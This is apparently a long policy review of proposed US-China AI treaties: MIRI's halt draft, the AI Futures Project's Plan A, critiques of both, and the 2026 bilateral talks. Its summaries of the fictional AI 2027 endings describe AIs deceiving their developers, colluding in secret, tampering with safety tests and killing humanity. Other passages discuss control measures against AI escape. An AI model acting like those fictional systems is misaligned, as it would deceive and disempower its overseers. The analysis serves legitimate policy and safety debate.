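The United States and China would be the first and perhaps the only members of an Executive Council that must act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, maintain the list of approved techniques and test new models. The body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

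The treaty published with the book would instead create a new international agency under a council of 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. A majority could order an inspection. A superpower would probably object to losing its veto, as the Soviet Union did in negotiations over the Baruch Plan.

The November draft avoids that quarrel, but it lets each superpower veto action against itself. It provides for "challenge inspections", in which a country must open a suspect site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so if American analysts suspected a hidden data centre in Guizhou, China could block the inspection. China could also reject individual inspectors.

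Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A similar rule would repair the draft. Without one, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft expects to keep monitoring China anyway, and on the suspicion that a Chinese refusal would raise.

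### Breaking the agreement and leaving it

A country that suspects a breach first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council may follow. As a last resort, Article XII lets any member sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or attack it militarily, whether or not the target has signed the agreement. The attacker must have "credible evidence", publicly explain its actions, say what would make it stop, and not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The other members agree not to retaliate.

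Hendrycks and colleagues object that mutual suspicion would wreck a voluntary moratorium. This objection has little force against the draft, which ultimately relies on the same threats as MAIM. The draft even improves on MAIM, because its red line is a number and inspectors may resolve doubts before anyone attacks.

The draft's main difficulty is that enforcing it between nuclear powers would be dangerous. Before attacking, each member judges for itself whether its evidence is credible. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the attacker could block a finding against itself. If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government might not feel bound by a clause that requires it not to regard the attack as provocation.

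The threat of force matters because a violator could move quickly. The draft leaves the world's AI chips in place so that people can keep using existing models. If a country expelled the inspectors and switched 100,000 H100s to training, it could match the largest training run of 2025 in about five months, or sooner with more chips, before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more. They rejected this option because they thought the world would lose too much, and they trust that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

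A member could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable all its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the other members could still attack any project it started. Scher and colleagues wanted to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

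These terms might restrain Brazil or Canada. But it's hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chips when withdrawing, and a superpower determined to race would have no reason to give a year's notice. The draft's notes mention stronger measures that its text leaves out: switches that let each superpower permanently shut off the other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or putting data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would restrain a superpower more than the withdrawal clause, if engineers could make them work.

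### Why they reject narrower deals

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Raschka's measurements from December 2026 suggest it might now take only three. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pact between the two countries would last only a couple of years before a third developer caught up. That would be too little time to solve a problem that might take decades.

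MIRI wants nearly every country to join, and argues that the coalition could achieve this because AI chip production depends on so few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all AI processors. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters. Those that stayed out would get no chips, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Taiwan, which China would not accept as a signatory, could declare itself bound by the rules, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

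A country outside the coalition might make progress by research alone. MIRI thinks it would need many years to overcome a shortage of chips that way, but its estimate of 60-fold progress a year makes that less certain. A few researchers who moved abroad could help such a country a great deal, so the coalition would discourage them from travelling, pay them to work on something safer, and threaten them with arrest if they went anyway.

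Scher and colleagues also consider some partial measures that would be easier to negotiate. One is to track only newly made chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. They object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Another is to pause for only five years, which they accept might reduce the risk substantially. But they doubt it would be enough, and they think it is easier to shorten a long halt than to extend a short one.

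A third suggestion is to pause briefly and have AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues worry that early systems would be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it. Researchers who prefer a controlled slowdown disagree. They expect systems well beyond today's to do useful work under close supervision, and they point out that a halt would deprive safety researchers of more capable models to study. *AI 2040* includes both a slowdown (Plan A), which it recommends, and a shutdown (Plan S).

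### A treaty that waits for danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposes a conditional treaty, which an article in the South China Morning Post set out in 2025. The United States and China would sign it now, but its restrictions would take effect only if AI models came too close to being able to cause a global catastrophe. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. The parties would enforce these judgments through controls on computing power that applied to them equally and replaced the current US export controls on China.

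A conditional treaty is attractive because experts disagree about whether dangerous AI is two years away or more than ten, and the treaty doesn't require them to agree. A government that thinks the danger is remote would expect to give up nothing for a long time. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. In the autumn of 2026, MIRI noted that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown, but a slowdown is a much weaker measure than a ban on training runs that use more than a five-hundredth of the compute used at the 2025 frontier.

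Everything then depends on the institutes recognising danger in time. MIRI argues that tests of existing models are already unreliable, partly because testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do. Testing also happens only after at least some of the training. If the institutes find that a finished model is dangerous, governments have to control every use of that model as well as new training, and someone may already have copied it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional treaty, describes training compute as a possible "initial filter" for finding high-risk models. That would help the institutes decide what to test, but as algorithms improved, some capable models would use too little compute to be flagged.

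The institutes would also belong to governments with a stake in their findings. An American institute would have an incentive not to declare a model too dangerous, because it would be telling its own president to stop when the United States was closest to winning. A Chinese institute would have an incentive to find danger in every American model that was ahead.

The two treaties are more similar in practice than they look, because a conditional treaty would also need most of MIRI's monitoring from the start. It could stop dangerous training quickly only if inspectors already knew where the chips were and could tell what they were being used for. Signing the monitoring first would be sensible if that is all the governments will accept, but a halt gets harder the longer it is delayed. Scher and colleagues designed their halt for a world in which existing models could not do much AI research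 on their own, and they judged in August 2025 that this was still the case. That is less certain now, because Rendall and colleagues saw signs of a self-reinforcing cycle by October 2026. If models already in use can speed up AI research substantially, banning the training of new ones is no longer enough, and inspectors must also monitor how people use the existing ones.

### What a halt would cost

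Military demand for hacking tools and autonomous weapons may be the hardest objection for the drafters to meet. The draft doesn't ban military AI as such. But to train a targeting system with more than 10²² operations, the Pentagon would need written approval from a Chinese inspector, who would check the training code, and China's army would need approval from an American. Scher and colleagues allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, with more reliance on automated monitoring. That would make the agreement easier for generals to accept, but a military base is also where a government would be most likely to run a covert project.

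Civilians would lose less at first, since they would keep today's models and developers could still build narrow systems for medicine or driving. But the draft would prevent any benefits from more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Its authors acknowledge that it would also hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead, but they think a 10% chance of extinction outweighs these losses.

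Whether a halt would save more lives than it loses depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and how long it would last. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, and a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, the lower risk would save 400 million of the world's eight billion people on average. A halt of a little over 13 years would lose as many lives by delaying superintelligence. People who also count future generations would accept a much longer halt, but those who think the risk is tiny, or that a halt would barely change it, would accept almost none.

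Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for their AI company, Mechanize, dispute the estimate of the risk. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no empirical evidence for their prediction. The case for the treaty does not depend on the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, since Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance. But a halt of decades is much easier to justify if making superintelligence safe is very hard, and Barnett and colleagues want evidence for that claim.

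A treaty that tracks chips, training runs and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this, but they expect the alternative to be worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral control as safeguards. These might restrain the American government, but they would do little to protect Chinese researchers, whose government already monitors anyone it wants to.

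The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had succeeded for years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and once the world had a monitored project to build it carefully. Since the Council acts by consensus, either superpower could prolong the halt after the other thought the safety problem was solved. The other government would then have to wait or leave the agreement.

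## Treaties in two published scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have written stories about how two governments might come to sign a treaty and what the years under it might be like. A draft treaty lists obligations but leaves these events out. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecasts a race to superintelligence and has two alternative endings. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a recommendation that describes, year by year, how things might go if the United States made good decisions. Its central proposal is a deal with China called Plan A.

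Writing a plan as a story tests whether its steps fit together. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group says it often wrote up an idea that seemed good, found that it contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between them. A policy paper that stays general can hide such conflicts. *Additional research for Plan A* therefore calls for other plans to be written in the same detail.

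A story cannot show how likely its steps are. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the plan has about an 11% chance of succeeding. Séb Krier, a critic who has worked for the British government, adds that detail can make a scenario seem more coherent than it is, and that a writer can pick assumptions that favour a particular outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that every possible future, including the real one, contains unlikely events. That is true, and a forecast can be useful even if many of its details are wrong, but a plan fails if a step it depends on does not happen.

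### AI 2027: two deals after superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By August 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's ten times faster, and DeepCent is two months behind. China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and the company's researchers find signs that it is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings, which follow from opposite 6–4 votes.

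In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In November China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. He fears that the United States could overthrow his government, and his experts have convinced him that AI systems may be disloyal. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. During 2028, each country's AI persuades the generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm rapidly. Meanwhile, the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans.

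America and China make the deal in 2029, and their AIs propose its main provision. The two countries stop their arms build-up and replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch each country switch its chips to the new model. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the AIs that designed it, neither of which cared about people. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

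In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead as a result, so the government gives it the computing power of its American competitors, which leaves it with five times as much as DeepCent. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Both countries have been working on ways to enforce such an agreement, but neither wants to be seen giving in or fully trusts the technical checks, so they do nothing. In February the American AI suggests a compromise as one of several options, but the president chooses to try to win.

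By June 2028 both countries have AIs that surpass humans at everything. The American one, Safer-4, is loyal, but the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is not. American diplomats say they could prove that DeepCent-2 is disloyal if they had access to its weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. They do run American-designed tests on their own computers, but the tests find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2 has long managed security on those computers.

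DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space, with the larger share going to Safer-4, and write a decoy treaty for the public that gives both governments nearly everything they want. To enforce the treaty, they design a new AI that will obey it over any later order, and chips that can run only that AI. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every chip, because once most chips run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war.

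Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. In about 2030 China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and the Communist Party loses power in a bloodless coup. A world government follows, nominally under the United Nations but obviously under American control.

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the governments keep their promises about chips, and inspectors can confirm it. The deals go wrong because the governments rely on AIs they cannot check to write the treaty and design the AI that enforces it. Confirming that this enforcer, Consensus-1, was on every chip would not expose the betrayal, because installing it is part of the plan. *AI 2027* considers whether lie detectors could help in the slowdown ending. American officials could swear under one that DeepCent-2 was a traitor, but China would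 not trust an American device, and DeepCent-2 might have tampered with a Chinese one.

Nobody knows whether a real AI could keep such a secret. But suspicion alone could ruin a treaty, because if Chinese officials thought their AI adviser might have struck a private bargain with the American one, they would have little reason to trust any text it recommended. Governments can avoid this problem by negotiating before their AIs become much better negotiators than they are. In *AI 2027*, the governments miss that chance in August 2027 and again at the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they are not recommending either ending.

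### Plan A: the deal before superintelligence

In Plan A, the two governments reach a deal before anyone has built superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, describes how this happens in *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, several shocks like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused convince American officials that they are losing control of events. Their analysts still insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts. The scenario assumes that American leaders choose wisely, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when they have reason to.

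According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. People can keep using existing ones. Training resumes after long negotiations, under rules that both governments can check.

The governments jointly control new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries watch the shipments. The governments also trace existing chips, of which the AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5%. They move the chips they find to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing.

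The United States puts nearly all of the American data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If either government breaks the deal, the other can cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained that its purpose is to make progress reversible. The world will have far more chips by the time a deal might collapse, and he wants a collapse to leave both countries with roughly what they had before the deal.

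From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba train stronger models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Most of the improvement comes from more computing power, because the deal holds back new algorithms. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that reason in readable text. A smaller model might match them by reasoning in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, but overseers would find it harder to notice if it were plotting.

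Companies have to publish how they train their models, a rule called "total research transparency". In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it because a model that learns after release could acquire abilities that nobody has tested, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too.

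In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities when it reaches about the level of the best human experts. Their main protection is then "control", meaning that the AIs could not escape even if they tried. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the governments halt before building one. During the halt, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend.

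Even with this slowdown, change would be faster than in any period in history. In the scenario the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The US government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The governments also confine and monitor AI-driven industry, because unequal growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

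Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are trustworthy, the governments give them the final say over a few things, such as nuclear weapons. An AI would then refuse to launch missiles if ordered to do so for no reason, but human leaders would still run everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that this date is partly a storytelling convenience, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to make sure, people should give them that time.

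### Why a decade

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Kokotajlo argues that a few months would not be enough. Developers could not find every dangerous fault by testing, because a disloyal AI that understood its situation might behave well until it no longer had to. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade would probably be too short, but a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might succeed in a few years.

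The group opposes waiting fifty years mainly because it thinks the deal would probably collapse. Alexander points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. Hidden chips would also become more dangerous as hardware and algorithms improved, until no government could be sure that others were complying. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed to other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent.

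A member of the team estimates about a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or seriously weaken before 2040. If the risk were the same every year, a deal that began in 2029 would have about a 25% chance of lasting until 2051 and a 4% chance of lasting fifty years. These odds support the case against a very long schedule, but they also give Plan A only about an even chance of lasting as long as it needs to.

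Another objection is that the halt would not hold. A commenter on Mowshowitz's survey argues that millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political order. The team replies that legal AI research would be public and closely regulated, and that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. This answers the worry that people would build superintelligence, but not the worry that the AIs would escape. To prevent escape, Plan A relies on guards, slow connections and AI monitors, and nobody has tested such measures on AIs of that ability.

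### Plans B and S

The AI Futures Project also sketches alternatives to the deal. One of them, Plan B, would use sabotage to slow rivals, much like the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. *AI 2027* offers a guess at how much time this could gain. In its slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the defences they force on DeepCent slow the Chinese company by 25% and later by 40%. At 60% of its normal speed, a rival needs five months to do three months' work, so a three-month lead would become a five-month one. The group says that every alternative short of a shutdown would leave at most a few months to try out alignment methods before people had to trust their AIs.

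Plan S is a shutdown, similar in aim to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group prefers Plan A mainly because it expects any agreement to weaken over time, and because Plan A gives the public large benefits along the way, which would give people a reason to support the deal.

Supporters of a shutdown have suggested using the extra decades to make people more intelligent, through genetic selection or brain implants, so that a wiser generation could decide what to build. The co-author who wrote the shutdown scenario doubts that most of humanity would adopt such methods within 60 years. A small group of enhanced people might race to superintelligence even faster. Mowshowitz reports that some people who doubt Plan A would succeed still argue for it, because negotiating it might build enough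 political will for a shutdown.

The choice between the two plans depends heavily on how long a deal can last and how hard alignment is. If alignment needs fifty years of human research, Plan A's decade helps little unless expert-level AIs can do most of that research. Someone who expects every treaty to fail within fifteen years would want to use those years for research.

### More chips and a faster race

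If the deal did collapse, the world would have far more computing power than when it began. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table shows what would happen to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

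| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 | About 14 hours |

The figure for 2040 is hard to believe. In the LessWrong discussion *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a commenter points out that some research takes time however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, any experiment that depends on its result has to wait a week. But an intelligence explosion that took two months instead of a year would still leave governments much less time to react.

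The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to eliminate the extra chips before anyone can use them. Davidson doubts that either government would carry it out. The victim of cheating would also lose its own data centres, because the cheater would retaliate. It would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace them, and by the 2030s these make up most of the economy. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter a government from punishing a cheat.

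The threat would also be weaker coming from China. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps chips in storage, in amounts that match what it had before the deal. The United States holds 80% of these stored chips and China holds 8%. If both countries lost their working data centres, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. The United States might therefore gain from punishing China, but China would fall far behind if it punished the United States. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that they could hold Washington to the deal.

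Davidson suggests that governments could let very reliable AIs decide when to bomb the data centres, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it.

He leans toward a different plan that would, at least at first, freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved too dangerous, but would struggle to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of existing chips. One supporter of a similar variant, "Plan A*", thinks severe limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves.

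*Additional research for Plan A* accepts that limits on compute might be easier to enforce, but favours growing compute because a secret project could copy a better algorithm but not a giant data centre. Davidson's plan would also bring hard-to-read AI systems sooner. He is unsure which approach is safer, but his argument for starting with the more reversible one is strong.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. It would make the best American algorithms public and let China nearly catch up in compute, so a later race would start from more equal positions. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination.

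### Algorithms that outrun the controls

Plan A would require companies to publish research that leads toward superintelligence, whereas Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that requiring publication invites disaster, because controlling the giant data centres would no longer protect anyone if someone discovered and published a method for training a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposes limiting such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories.

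One reply is that secrecy might not keep a deal stable either. If officials from both countries learned of such a method, both governments could secretly use it, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's safety claims were sound. The AI Futures Project says Plan A does slow algorithmic progress considerably, because regulators can ban the use of a dangerous technique after it is discovered. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute and would not help a small project much.

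A ban on using a technique doesn't protect people from anyone who ignores the ban. In the 2031 dispute, the scenario itself describes the published discovery as a "huge gift" to any secret project. A government that decided to break the deal would also have each banned technique ready to use. The group considers a sudden breakthrough that works on little hardware unlikely, since researchers have tried for years to imitate the brain's efficiency without success. That record is reasonable evidence about the past, but in the later 2030s of Plan A, billions of expert-level AIs would be at work, some of them on AI research.

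### Power and surveillance

Critics also say Plan A would create a surveillance state. Alexander responds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He compares the chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and keep records, and he says most people barely notice. He expects the rules to make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated American industries and to raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

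Ordinary computers would need no licence. Training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and personal computers, linked together, and no government could arrange that in secret. Governments might have to tax consumer devices or require them to use chips that cannot train AI, but only if production were heading for about twice today's level.

Alexander is convincing about the chips themselves, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses more on what people do with them. Under Plan A, governments could read almost everything that passes through an AI, at a time when most businesses and political campaigns would depend on one. Plan A promises that some consumer services will keep no records, but by the essay's account, it caps fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, partly private use at 100 million, and use with no privacy guarantee at 100 billion. If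 all three reached their caps, about one millionth of the world's AI computing would be fully private.

A co-author replied that the plan would still work with much more privacy and without its ban on new open-weight models. The AI Futures Project also argues that the US government can already look inside any data centre, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see how companies train their models while keeping private conversations confidential. The scenario forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, so no single company or president will control the only powerful AI.

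Krier thinks this underestimates the danger from governments, which have committed most of history's worst abuses of power. He finds little to restrain officials who misuse the monitoring, which the AI Futures Project designed to catch countries that break the deal. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more generally that governments carrying out any plan to spread power could choose a nearly identical plan that keeps the power for themselves. For example, they could adopt Plan A without its privacy rules and still check each other's chips.

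The co-author accepted that governments could do this but said the same was true of the other plans. Alexander similarly concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require companies to publish their algorithms. The two governments could enforce the limits on chips by threatening each other's data centres, but neither would have much reason to enforce the promises the other had made to its own citizens.

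### Wise leaders and missing rules

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, calls the approach of *AI 2040* "selective optimism". The scenario assumes good American decisions for more than a decade, and readers cannot easily tell which events Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect and which they hope for. They admit they could have made this clearer. The scenario partly attributes the good decisions to trustworthy AI forecasters that advise voters and politicians. This explanation works only if the advisers really are trustworthy, and in *AI 2027* governments trust their AI advisers just as much and lose everything.

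The deal would depend less on wise leaders if it had good rules for settling disputes, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that it has almost none. Plan A explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's data centres, but short of that the two leaders can only bargain and threaten, as they do in 2031. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also doubts that the omission is accidental, since any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

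This essay also raises the risk that a country might carry out the threat when nobody has cheated. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might destroy both countries' data centres to gain an advantage. Beijing might equally fear that an unstable American president would destroy them on impulse. Davidson has the opposite worry, that nobody would carry out the threat after real cheating. A government could have both fears and refuse to sign because of them.

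The co-author invited readers to suggest something better, and argued that even a loose arrangement would improve on a race without one. Kokotajlo compares such an arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments had been close to enemies and kept spying on each other, but their staffs worked together constantly and settled problems as they arose. However, those allies faced a visible enemy, while Plan A needs the United States and China to keep believing in a danger that they would not see if the plan succeeded.

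Other readers doubt the domestic politics. One argues that an American government worried enough to sign such a deal would take over the AI companies, which is close to what happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Krier finds it absurd to expect the Chinese public to see what regulators are doing and why. Mowshowitz replies that politics can change quickly in a crisis. In January 2020, few people would have predicted that governments would soon order most of their citizens to stay at home.

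Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he likens to Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

The schedule may also be too slow. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the scenario's deal begins in 2029. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has taken over programming. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. In the meantime, he recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and work on devices that could verify what a data centre is doing.

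## Small agreements before a large one

Plan A would have the two governments trace nearly every AI chip in the world and move their data centres to places where the other side could destroy them. Washington and Beijing have barely begun to talk about AI and are unlikely to start with measures this large. Several American policy institutes think they should start instead with limited, practical steps, such as comparing how each country tests its models and agreeing whom to call when a model does something dangerous. The United States and China took a few of these steps in 2026.

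### What the talks should cover

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls a grand bargain to ease the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". The Carnegie Endowment published the article on May 13, the day before the two presidents met in Beijing. Singer would limit the talks to the most extreme risks and start with testing. AI companies employ "red teams", who try to make a model misbehave so that the company can fix the weakness before release. The two sides could discuss how best to organise these teams without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could help someone build a weapon.

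In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from both governments instead of a negotiation. The experts would explain how they handle a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Each government would then decide for itself what to adopt. MacCarthy and Schonander consider two other proposals too ambitious until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on both countries' AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

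Two other institutes responded to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds the word vague and proposes a definition. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and incentives would push any company that crossed that threshold to move computing power and staff to new applications or safety work. IFP would use the talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing these risks and to start discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use, without requiring either country to slow down yet.

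The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes furthest, recommending that American officials brief the Chinese on a recent case in which AI models escaped their developer's control, then ask directly whether China is open to slowing frontier AI development. On September 8, twelve days before the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center finds some hope in his reasoning, because China's willingness to pause would remove his objection, but concedes that he might find another.

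These proposals differ in what they require of the other side. A better test for dangerous models would help the United States whatever China does, so the United States can adopt one without trusting China. The same is true of the Center's proposal that both countries publish their research on controlling AI, because an American method that made Chinese models safer would benefit Americans too. But a country that slows its frontier research alone may lose its lead. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach rules out making one country's restraint depend on the other's, as a settlement on superintelligence would need to do.

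### The official record

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, and China sent political and foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted the Americans to lift export controls. The conversation shifted to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed to meet again, but the next official AI dialogue did not take place until September 2026.

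In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its policy conditional on the other's. The governments negotiated when and where to announce the affirmation.

Talks revived after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese Foreign Ministry was less specific, saying the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin for about eighteen.

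The dialogue began on September 20 in New York, as part of trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep such talks separate from export controls, so trade negotiations were an awkward setting. China had also been seeking technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz.

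Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. Apart from the American term "super intelligence", the passages on AI differ in two small ways. The White House text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes, says the countries "established" a dialogue, while the Chinese text says they agreed "on the establishment" of one. The next exchange would be held "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text. Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both add a communication channel for AI incidents.

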